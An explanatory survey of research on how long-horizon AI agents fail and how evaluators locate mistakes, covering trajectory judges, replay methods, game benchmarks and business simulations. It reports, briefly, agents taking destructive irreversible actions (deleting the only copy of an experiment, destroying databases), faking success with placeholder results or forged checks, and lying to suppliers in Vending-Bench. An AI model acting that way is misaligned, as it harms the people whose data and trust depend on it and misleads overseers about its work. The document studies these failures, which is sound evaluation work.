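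The study also looked for harmful actions, including in runs that passed. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Across all runs, the main judge identified 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. It classified all of them as unnecessary and 75% of them as irreversible. Annotators had labelled 54% of these steps as correct, so even careful step labels would miss many of them.

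Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. An evaluator who audits only failed runs would miss all of these cases. Some agents also faked success, for example by writing placeholder results or forging a check.

### Can language models find the first mistake?

The study released 1,423 labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Six models acted as judges and tried to find the first mistake in each run. For runs that contain a mistake, the table shows how often each judge named the exact step and, for software runs, how often it came within three steps.

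| Judge | Software | Software, within three steps | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science results look better partly because those runs average only about 12 steps. A judge that gets within three steps of the error may be accurate enough for a developer, since reading seven steps is much quicker than reading 30. But even the best judge came that close in fewer than half of the software runs.

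Claude Opus 4.6 scored low as a judge because it detected that something was wrong in only 31.7% of the faulty software runs, so it could not locate the mistake in the rest. In the runs it did flag, it identified the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes detecting a failure as far easier than locating it. It measures detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) and recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags):

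F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. But a judge that simply flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many of the runs contain mistakes. Five of the six judges scored below this baseline on software. The judges clearly beat it only on the science runs, where the best judge scored 80% and flagging every run would score 54%.

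### A small model trained to find mistakes

The same team trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run. Another model first wrote explanations of the human labels, and Scout learned to imitate them. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with mistakes, the step score is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct multiplied by the share of wrong steps it labels wrong. For a run without mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step correct, and 0 otherwise.

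Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. In a run of 30 steps with three mistakes, a model that called every step correct would get a step score of 0.5 if the shares were averaged, but it gets zero when they are multiplied. A model that catches two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags three good steps gets 0.89 × 0.67, or 0.59, and a total reward of about 0.71. The verdict term gives 0.3 to a model that flags only good steps, so it can learn something before it finds its first real mistake.

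The study reports that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges on 258 runs held out from training. In another test, an agent attempted each task several times, and Scout chose the attempt it rated most likely to be correct. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench.

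The first two comparisons are with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% alone, so Scout's advantage over the best single agent was only 1.2 points, or six of 500 tasks. The larger gain on Terminal-Bench was measured on 89 tasks, where the attempts Scout chose solved about five more tasks than those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Choosing a good attempt also does not require finding the exact step where a bad one went wrong.

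### Breaking the diagnosis into smaller checks

A judge can also work from a list of specific problems instead of the bare trajectory. The AgentRx system of Barke and colleagues writes checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, a check counts them in the data the shop returned. AgentRx logs each failed check with its evidence, and an LLM judge uses this log to choose the critical failure step.

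They tested it on 170 failed runs. The last two columns give the share in which it named the exact step.

| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 customer-service runs | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 44 web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| 45 runs from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

AgentRx's headline improvement of 75% is over an adapted version of the 2025 method. The relative gain over a plain judge averages about 19% and depends on choosing the best variant for each row. For cloud incidents, that variant used a checklist of failure types without the log of violations. The cheaper form of AgentRx, which writes all its checks at once, cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

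A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that belief. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such symptoms from causes by following each error through the run. They first annotated 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. Of the 331 errors that had not decided the outcome, agents later repaired 61.9%. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm.

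TRAJDEBUG first looks for statements or actions that conflict with the task, the earlier trajectory or the agent's own reasoning, and it must quote both sides of each conflict. It then groups conflicts that concern the same fact or instruction and checks whether the agent resolved them. An error remains a candidate if it left a lasting effect or if repairing it took more than half of the run. Finally, a language model chooses the candidate that best explains the failure.

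Averaged over seven sets of runs, TRAJDEBUG identified the exact step in 34.1% of cases. The same underlying model did so in 25.7% of cases with a simple prompt and 23.1% with AgentRx's method. The comparison puts AgentRx at some disadvantage, because the labels follow the 2025 definition of a decisive error and AgentRx looks for the critical failure step. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.3% with a simple prompt, so a stronger model may help nearly as much as a more elaborate method.

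Longer runs were harder for every method. On 86 software runs averaging 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG's accuracy was 24.4%, against 17.4% for the same model with a simple prompt, a difference of only six runs.

Qi and colleagues also gave an agent the diagnoses as advice for retrying the tasks it had failed. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a simple prompt raised it to 87.3%, so the more accurate diagnoses added less than two points. The experiment had no group that retried without advice, and some retries would probably have succeeded without it. In a harder test, advice drawn from one set of failures improved success on new tasks by 5.7 points on average.

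### Finding the step without step labels

Human step labels are expensive, and two methods try to do without them. Both use a language model's internal representation of each step, which is a long list of numbers.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network called OAT on about 100 successful runs. It learns how these representations normally change over a run. When it reads a failed run, it scores each step by the squared distance between the actual representation and the expected one:

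anomaly score = ‖actual − expected‖²

OAT then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold, set so that 80% of steps in other successful runs score below it.

Yeh and colleagues label every uncorrected error that contributed to a failure, rather than a single decisive one, because several mistakes may jointly cause a failure and it is hard to verify what correcting one would have done. On tasks like those in its training data, OAT had an F1 of 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was a weak baseline, since choosing one step at random scored 0.255. A standard anomaly detector that scored each step separately reached 0.411, which suggests that modelling the whole path added little.

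OAT's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about seven milliseconds per run, or about a second if it also has to compute the representations, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds. This speed could make it useful for choosing which runs a person should read first.

Learning from failed runs is harder because they mix good and bad steps, with nothing to tell them apart. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that most steps are ordinary even in a failed run. Their method, SOAP, finds the main directions in which the steps' representations vary and gives a step a high score if its representation has little in common with a chosen range of those directions.

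The highest score often falls too late, on an error message or a failed retry instead of the mistake that led to it. SOAP therefore passes part of each score back to earlier steps:

final score = own score + γ × weighted average of later steps' scores

The weights come from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, and γ sets how much to pass back. This raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on one set of short runs from the 2025 dataset, but only from 61.4% to 61.8% on a larger collection. On the first set, the best prompted method using the same small model scored 39.7%, and OAT scored 16.7%.

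SOAP still needs some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose the range of directions, the layers of the model to read and the value of γ. A developer with a new kind of agent would need some labelled failures to make these choices.

### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

All these methods use only a finished trajectory. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that this is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Their objection also applies to the labels from HORIZON's judge. They argue that a causal claim requires restoring the run to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue.

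Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea. In October 2026, they gave 13 models 62 failed runs by smaller agents working in a simulated online shop. The runs averaged 66 steps. Each model had to choose a step and propose one replacement action. The software then restored the shop to its earlier state, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, it did the same with the agent's original action:

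causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second term is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on another try. Replaying the original action from a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected runs that failed reliably.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results suggest that current models can often find a useful place to intervene. The scores are not comparable with the accuracies on TRAVERSE, because many different steps may allow a successful repair.

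One run shows how much the choice of step matters. The agent had issued a customer's refunds but then sent an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, compared with three in five that succeeded with the original refund.

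Scoring each model on whether it chose the same step as most other models would have put GPT-6 Astra first instead of eighth. But a successful repair doesn't show that the chosen step was the original mistake either. In the committee example, replacing step 6 with another look at the user's request could save the run, even though the errors came earlier.

Replay can also blame too many steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent would succeed in 28% of restarts anyway, at least one of three attempts would succeed by luck about 63% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how the distribution of outcomes changes when the agent chooses a step again. When steps matter only in combination, it divides the blame between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Steps 3 and 4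 of the committee run would each get half, because the invitation is right only if both are corrected. So far, tests of this method have used only synthetic examples.

The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved files had omitted the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final outcomes were all the same, so checking only those would have missed the problem. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using an environment without randomness and checking that every replayed observation matches the original exactly. Many real tasks allow neither, since some actions, such as emailing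 a customer, cannot be undone.

### The advantage of hindsight

Someone who knows how a run ended can easily mistake bad luck for a bad decision. If an agent books one of two equally good hotels and that hotel later cancels, choosing the other would have saved the trip, but the choice was not a mistake. The first-mistake definition excludes such cases. Barke and colleagues include failures that were not the agent's fault, such as a broken connection or a request that lacked necessary information. Including them is useful for repairing the whole system, but counting them against the model would be unfair.

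Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. The supervisor watched each run and could replace one action just before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 points with the finished run to 30.6 points live. Three other models showed no significant difference, so the benefit of hindsight may vary between models. Sol could usually have intervened live at the step it named afterwards, but in 40% of the runs it acted earlier, mostly by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

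## How do game benchmarks show where agents get stuck?

Replaying a run requires an environment that software can restore exactly, which is easier with games than with most real work. An evaluator can start every agent from the same saved game and read each agent's score, position or remaining lives directly from the program instead of interpreting a screenshot. Games also have built-in milestones, such as levels and checkpoints, so the evaluator can record an agent's progress at every step and see where it stopped advancing.

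In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and a copy of Minecraft. They added code to each game that exposes about seven relevant values from its internal state. The game pauses while the model decides what to do, so being slow doesn't put a model at a disadvantage, whereas it would under the 90-minute limit in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Each game has five tasks, and an agent gets up to 100 actions per task.

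### The furthest point in a run

Like AgentBoard, GameWorld scores a run by the best progress the agent reached:

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

Values below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 as 1. If the task is to collect 20 coins, and an agent starting with none gets 8 before it falls into a pit, its progress is 0.4. The game then restarts while the action count continues, and the agent keeps its 0.4 even if it collects fewer coins on the next attempt. Ouyang and colleagues chose this rule so that one early mistake would not ruin the score of an otherwise competent run.

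The rule makes sense for games in which a single badly timed jump is fatal, but the score doesn't show where the agent spent its actions. Suppose three agents all reach 8 coins. The first makes steady progress and gets there at action 100. The second gets there at action 20 and then walks into a wall 80 times. The third falls into the same pit five times. All three score 0.4, although only the first might have finished if it had been allowed more actions.

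Restarts also give an agent that fails quickly more chances to succeed by luck. If an agent has a 20% chance of clearing the pit on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of clearing it at least once in five attempts. An evaluator could separate these cases by publishing the number of restarts and the action at which the agent reached its best score.

Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models, some with two kinds of controls, for a total of 18 agents. Two postgraduate students also played, with the same limit of 100 actions. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that every successful run has a progress of 1.

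| Player | Success rate | Average progress | Average progress on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised human | 77.1% | 82.6% | 24% |
| Novice human | 55.3% | 64.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (best agent) | 21.2% | 41.9% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 21% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that agents often make meaningful partial progress without finishing. That is true, but on the tasks they failed, the humans got no further than the best agent did. Their lead in average progress comes entirely from the tasks they completed. (The tasks that defeated the humans were probably harder, so this doesn't mean that the agents were equally capable on the rest.)

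A heatmap shows each agent's average progress on each game, from red (low) to green (high). Many models make the most progress in running games, such as Temple Run 2, and mostly struggle with simulations, such as managing a shop. However, progress in running games differs little between agents. All 18 averaged between 49% and 56% on them, compared with 26% to 56% on puzzles. In many running games the character moves forward by itself, so an agent may make some progress while doing very little. Testing an agent that never presses a key would show how much progress requires no input.

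Each cell of the heatmap averages five tasks, so a value of 40% could mean that the agent completed two tasks and made no progress on the other three, or that it got 40% of the way through all five. This difference matters to developers because an agent that stops at the same point in every task may lack a specific skill.

Grouping the games by the skill they demand is more useful for finding such a gap. Agents did comparatively well on strategy games, such as 2048 and Minesweeper, and on games that need fast reactions. They did much worse on three games that depend on a well-timed click or key press, such as Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower. These three games need little planning, so better planning would probably not help agents much on them.

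Agents can also fall just short of the goal. In one Minecraft run, the agent gathered 90% of the required material before running out of actions. As with the near-misses in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the score doesn't show whether the agent was stuck or just too slow. Knowing when it last collected material would help distinguish the two.

### Agents that know they are stuck

In *PokeGym*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents do when they stop advancing. Their benchmark uses *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, a game set in a three-dimensional city. The agent sees only images, while a separate program reads the game's memory to check whether the agent has succeeded. Each of the 30 tasks, such as finding and talking to a hotel owner, has a limit of between 180 and 360 steps. Eight models attempted each task five times. They included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both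 now have stronger successors.

The program has access to the character's position, so it can count ineffective moves, in which the agent tries to walk but doesn't move, usually because something is in the way. Models with more ineffective moves on a quest tended to succeed less often. The correlations were −0.57, −0.65 and −0.52 for three levels of detail in the instructions, so ineffective moves account for roughly 27% to 42% of the variation in success. Some quests may have more obstacles and also be harder for other reasons.

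The table compares successful and failed runs on navigation tasks.

| Model | Ineffective moves, successful runs | Ineffective moves, failed runs | Longest streak, successful runs | Longest streak, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 12.9% | 22.2% | 5.8 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.1% | 5.5% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.3% | 6.8% | 2.6 | 3.8 |

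Qwen3.5-35B clearly got stuck against obstacles when it failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 bumped into things almost as often when it succeeded as when it failed, so its failures must usually have had another cause. The percentages are a fairer comparison than the streaks, because a failed run continues until the budget runs out and so has more time to produce a long streak.

To find out whether agents noticed that they were stuck, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each failed run's written reasoning with the character's actual movements. It used four categories:

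- **Unaware deadlock:** the agent is stuck, but its reasoning describes the path as clear or the plan as working.
- **Aware deadlock:** the agent recognises that it is stuck, but its attempts to get free fail.
- **Lost:** the agent moves freely but never finds the target.
- **Execution failure:** the agent sees the target but can't complete the last part, for example because it presses the button from too far away.

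Execution failures were common in all five models analysed. Among the other failures, the Qwen models mostly had unaware deadlocks, while GPT-5.2 mostly had aware ones. GPT-5.2 was also the judge that labelled the failures, including its own. Its labels matched human labels on 100 of the same runs with an F1 of 0.74, which is good enough to show a large difference between models.

The two kinds of deadlock seem to need different fixes. A warning might help an agent that hasn't detected it is stuck, but one that has detected it needs a way to escape. Zhang and colleagues tested both fixes on GPT-5.2, intervening whenever it made three ineffective moves in a row. Telling the agent it was stuck lowered its average success rate from 58.7% to 43.3%, while forcing it to take three steps backwards raised the rate to 62.2%.

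Telling GPT-5.2 that it was stuck made it perform considerably worse, possibly because the message distracted it from its task or made it abandon a route that was nearly right. The paper takes this first result as confirmation that GPT-5.2 had already detected that it was stuck, but in that case the message should have made no difference.

The second result is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that escaping from deadlocks, rather than high-level planning, is the main obstacle to success. If so, forcing the character to take three steps backwards to escape should have helped a lot. It added only 3.5 points, and success on tasks that combine several skills fell from 51.1% to 46.7%. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because the three steps may not always free the character.

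Their own tests with different instructions suggest that planning matters too. The combined tasks had the same in-game obstacles whether the instructions listed the steps or gave just the final goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 60% of the time with the steps listed, but only 6.7% with just the goal. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 26.7%.

One of their measurements can't support their interpretation. They calculated how varied an agent's actions were during streaks of at least three ineffective moves, and found almost no variety in many successful runs. They read this as deliberate recovery, in contrast to the erratic behaviour of agents that failed. But GPT-5.2's longest streak in successful combined tasks averaged 0.74 moves, so few of those runs can have contained a streak of three, and the value is low mostly because there were no such streaks to measure.

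### Going in circles on Wikipedia

An agent can also get stuck even when every action works. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game where the player follows links from one Wikipedia page to another. The model sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has already visited, and it has 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route takes three or four links in easy games and seven or eight in hard ones.

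They define a loop as any return to a page the agent has already visited, and report three measures:

- Loop frequency is the share of games that contain a loop.
- Recovery rate is the share of those games that the agent still wins.
- Maximum revisits is the number of times the agent visited its most-visited page, averaged over games.

| Model and difficulty | Loop frequency | Recovery rate | Success rate |
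|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, easy | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 3, hard | 86% | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% | 18% |

Kimi K2 and the Llama model looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered more often, a difference that loop frequency alone doesn't capture. On hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page an average of 6.2 times, while GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page 7.1 times. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1, won 29% of the hard games.

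The table gives Claude's recovery rate on hard games as 12%, a figure from the paper's appendix. The paper's main text gives 1%, which can't be right. Only 8% of Claude's hard games had no loop, so with a 1% recovery rate it could have won at most about 9% of its hard games, half its actual success rate. A 12% recovery rate is consistent with that success rate.

Ziomek and colleagues also found that a model's success rate falls by about one percentage point for each additional point of loop frequency. They present this as strong evidence that models fail because they can't change their plans. But most of the relationship follows from the definition of a loop, because an agent can only lose without one by visiting a new page at all 30 steps, which rarely happens. If agents won every game without a loop and lost every game with one, the slope would be exactly −1, whatever caused the loops.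 An agent that doesn't know which subjects are connected would also revisit pages.

The recovery rate and the agents' written reasoning are better evidence about planning. In 36 games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, Gemini 3 looped in about two thirds of its games and Claude Opus 4.5 in slightly fewer. The models nearly always remarked that they had been on the page before, but like GPT-5.2 in PokeGym, they often noticed the problem without solving it.

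In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. It found the right district by step 8, then spent nearly all of the remaining steps alternating between the pages for two nearby towns, Rewari and Bawal. Each choice was reasonable by itself, since either page might have listed the village. The prompt showed which pages the model had visited but not why it had left them, which may have made it easier for the model to repeat the same reasoning.

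In another game, Gemini 3 chose the link to Athens from the page on the Parthenon at step 9 and again at step 15. It returned to the Parthenon page at step 26, wrote that it was in a loop, chose Ephesus instead and won. A benchmark that stopped runs at the first repeated choice would have recorded this game as a loss.

The software also has the shortest distance from every page to the target, so the benchmark could show where agents get stuck by recording that distance at each step. The record would show whether an agent keeps moving among pages one link from the target or never leaves the wrong subject.

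### Failing to discover the rules

The puzzles in *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) require the agent to work out hidden rules by experiment. In Turn On Lights, for example, it has 200 steps to switch on every light, but some lights respond only when others are on or off. In Repo System, it has 120 steps to install a compatible set of software packages. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model on both, with success rates of 44% on Turn On Lights and 66% on Repo System, compared with 82% and 78% for people.

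Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and labelled the problems by hand.

| Problem | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | 38 | 81% |
| Failure to use earlier information | 27 | 57% |
| Repeating invalid actions | 13 | 28% |
| Poor planning | 2 | 4% |

A run could have several labels, and at least 18 runs had both of the first two. These two problems are hard to separate because an agent that forgets an experiment's result may look as if it never ran the experiment.

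Limited exploration includes settling on an explanation too soon. Suppose light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 2 and then light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters. It will then not know why light 3 stops responding after it switches on light 1. A careful experimenter would have changed one light at a time.

An experiment supports the finding that planning was rarely the problem. When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini the hidden rules, it solved every Turn On Lights puzzle and 97% of the Repo System tasks. But in a third environment, where the agent runs an electricity grid for 120 days, Gemini's success rate was 30% without the rules and 17% with them, so something other than discovering the rules must have been difficult.

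The evidence about memory is less clear. Xu and colleagues varied how many recent turns Gemini was given in Repo System. It succeeded in 66% of runs with 200 turns, 70% with 150, 77% with 100 and 71% with 50. They conclude that about 100 turns works best. But if a turn is one step, 150 and 200 turns both cover an entire 120-step run, so the four-point difference between them is due to chance. The seven-point advantage of 100 turns over 150 isn't much larger, so it may be due to chance too.

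They also plotted how the share of tasks solved grew with the number of steps. For most models, the curve flattened well before the step limit, which suggests that more steps would not have helped much. Any benchmark that records when each run succeeded can publish such a curve.

### Detecting a stall by rule

Reading runs by hand takes too long for a large benchmark, but software can detect many stalls if it has access to the environment's state. A general rule is to flag a run when the agent has reached no new state or milestone for a set number of steps, k. The benchmarks above suggest several narrower rules, which would flag different runs.

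| Rule | What it flags | What it misses | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ineffective moves in a row (PokeGym) | Walking into a wall | Circling in an open space | Waiting for someone to move out of a doorway |
| Same action in the same state twice in a row, without progress (OdysseyArena) | Pressing a switch that doesn't respond | Alternating between two actions | Retrying after a temporary fault |
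| Any return to an earlier state (LLM-WikiRace) | Circling between pages | Wandering through new but irrelevant pages | Going back once to try a better link |
| No new milestone for k steps | All of these, if they last long enough | Stalls shorter than k | A long but useful search |

Whether Gemini's alternation between Rewari and Bawal counts as a loop depends on the definition. It is clearly a loop under the LLM-WikiRace definition, but it would not count under OdysseyArena's rule because the agent never made the same choice twice in a row.

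The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a new state. The data that GameWorld reads from its Mario game include a clock, so if every value counted, every step would produce a new state and the rule would never flag anything. In a three-dimensional game, an agent trapped in a corner may shift slightly with each attempt. Dividing the map into squares and recording only the agent's square would catch this, as long as the squares are larger than these shifts but small enough that crossing a room counts as movement.

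Repeating an action in the same state is sure to be wasted effort only if the result can't change. In Turn On Lights it can't, because the rules are fixed and the agent can see every light. But trying again might work on a website that is temporarily down, or in a game where an enemy is about to move away. A rule that treats repeated actions as wasted effort can therefore work well in one environment and be wrong in another.

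Patient exploration is the hardest case for a stall rule. OdysseyArena includes a simulated stock market in which hidden factors drive prices. Xu and colleagues wrote a simple trading program that buys nothing until it has enough days of data to calculate how the factors affect each stock. It earned an average profit of 192%, compared with 68% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they knew what kind of rule to look for, but waiting clearly helped. A stall rule based on the agent's cash and shares would have flagged the program while it waited, which was its most useful period.

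Counting an agent as stuck only when it reaches neither new states nor new milestones avoids some of these false alarms. An agent that searches twenty empty rooms for a key keeps reaching new states, so it isn't flagged. But this rule also misses PokeGym's lost agents, which keep moving through new places without getting closer to the target. An evaluator can report both the steps since the last new state and the steps since the last milestone to show which kind of stall occurred.

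One reasonable way to choose k is to measure the gaps between milestones in successful runs. If 95% of them are shorter than 40 steps, a gap of 60 is worth examining. The limit should probably differ between tasks, since finding a hidden door takes longer than walking down a corridor. It will also be too strict for a new agent that explores more thoroughly than the agents used to set it.

Using the rule to flag a stall is therefore safer than using it to end the run. WebArena stops an agent after repeated identical actions, which saves money but makes recovery impossible to measure. If the run continues, the evaluator can count how many flagged agents later reach a new milestone. A high count would mean that the agents are good at recovering or that k is too small, and reading a sample of the flagged runs would usually show which.

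## How do business simulations report collapse late in a run?

In GameWorld, an agent that fails can start again and keeps its best progress, but an agent that manages a simulated company can lose all the money it has accumulated over hundreds of simulated days. Many mistakes also take effect long after the agent makes them, so a company that buys too much stock in January may not run out of cash until May. Bankruptcy then ends the run. Averaging only up to that point can hide the collapse, as happened with EnterpriseArena, and reports on other business simulations hide or show it in other ways.

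### A vending machine in 2025

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets the prices and has a second agent restock the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the company's net worth, which includes unsold goods at their wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model, and one person also played for five hours.

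| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day sales stopped | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

The mean doesn't show how unreliable Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, and the lowest net worth is misleading too. Sonnet's lowest was $476, exactly the opening $500 less twelve daily fees, so the agent in that run almost certainly sold nothing. GPT-4o had a lower minimum even though it sold at least 108 items in every run. An agent that breaks down in its first weeks can therefore have a higher minimum than one that keeps trading at a loss.

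The day sales stopped is more useful, because it works like the stall rules for games. Readers also need the last column to interpret it, since the message limit lets some agents reach later days than others. The person was still selling when the session ended on day 67.

Many breakdowns began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

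A few agents recovered. One using Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and it went on to make some sales.

### Did full context windows cause the breakdowns?

Each model could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its run. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when this window filled up, by comparing the average day it filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, and they conclude that growing input length alone can't explain the breakdowns.

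That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its context window filled on day 111. Its mean and lowest net worth are identical, as are its mean and lowest sales, so its figures probably come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows cause breakdowns, because an agent that does less each day fills its window later and also gets through more days before its messages run out.

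Changing the size of the window is a better test of whether losing old information is the main problem. If it were, GPT-4o mini should have done better with larger windows, but it did worse. Longer inputs may have confused the model.

### The leading models no longer go bankrupt

Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, extended the run to a full simulated year in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may now cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. The change matters because the Sonnet agent with the highest net worth in the 2025 results kept ordering goods while its storeroom filled up.

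Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 over six. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

The leaderboard gives each model's average balance with a margin, but not its lowest balance or number of bankruptcies. If the margin is a standard error, none of a model's five runs can have ended more than four margins below its average. If it is a standard deviation, the limit is tighter. GPT-5.5, in ninth place that month with $7,524 ± $1,346, therefore can't have had a run that ended below about $2,100. The same holds for the rest of the top ten, so none of them can have gone bankrupt. Andon Labs also reports that the best models use their tools at a steady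 rate all year, unlike the 2025 models, whose activity declined.

A large balance does not show how the agent made the money. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for.

A small balance can be just as hard to interpret. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. The agent recognised the benchmark, suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It may have kept its orders small because of this suspicion or for another reason.

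### The best run and all the runs

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt as soon as its cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations, complaints and other data. The score is the cash left on day 500.

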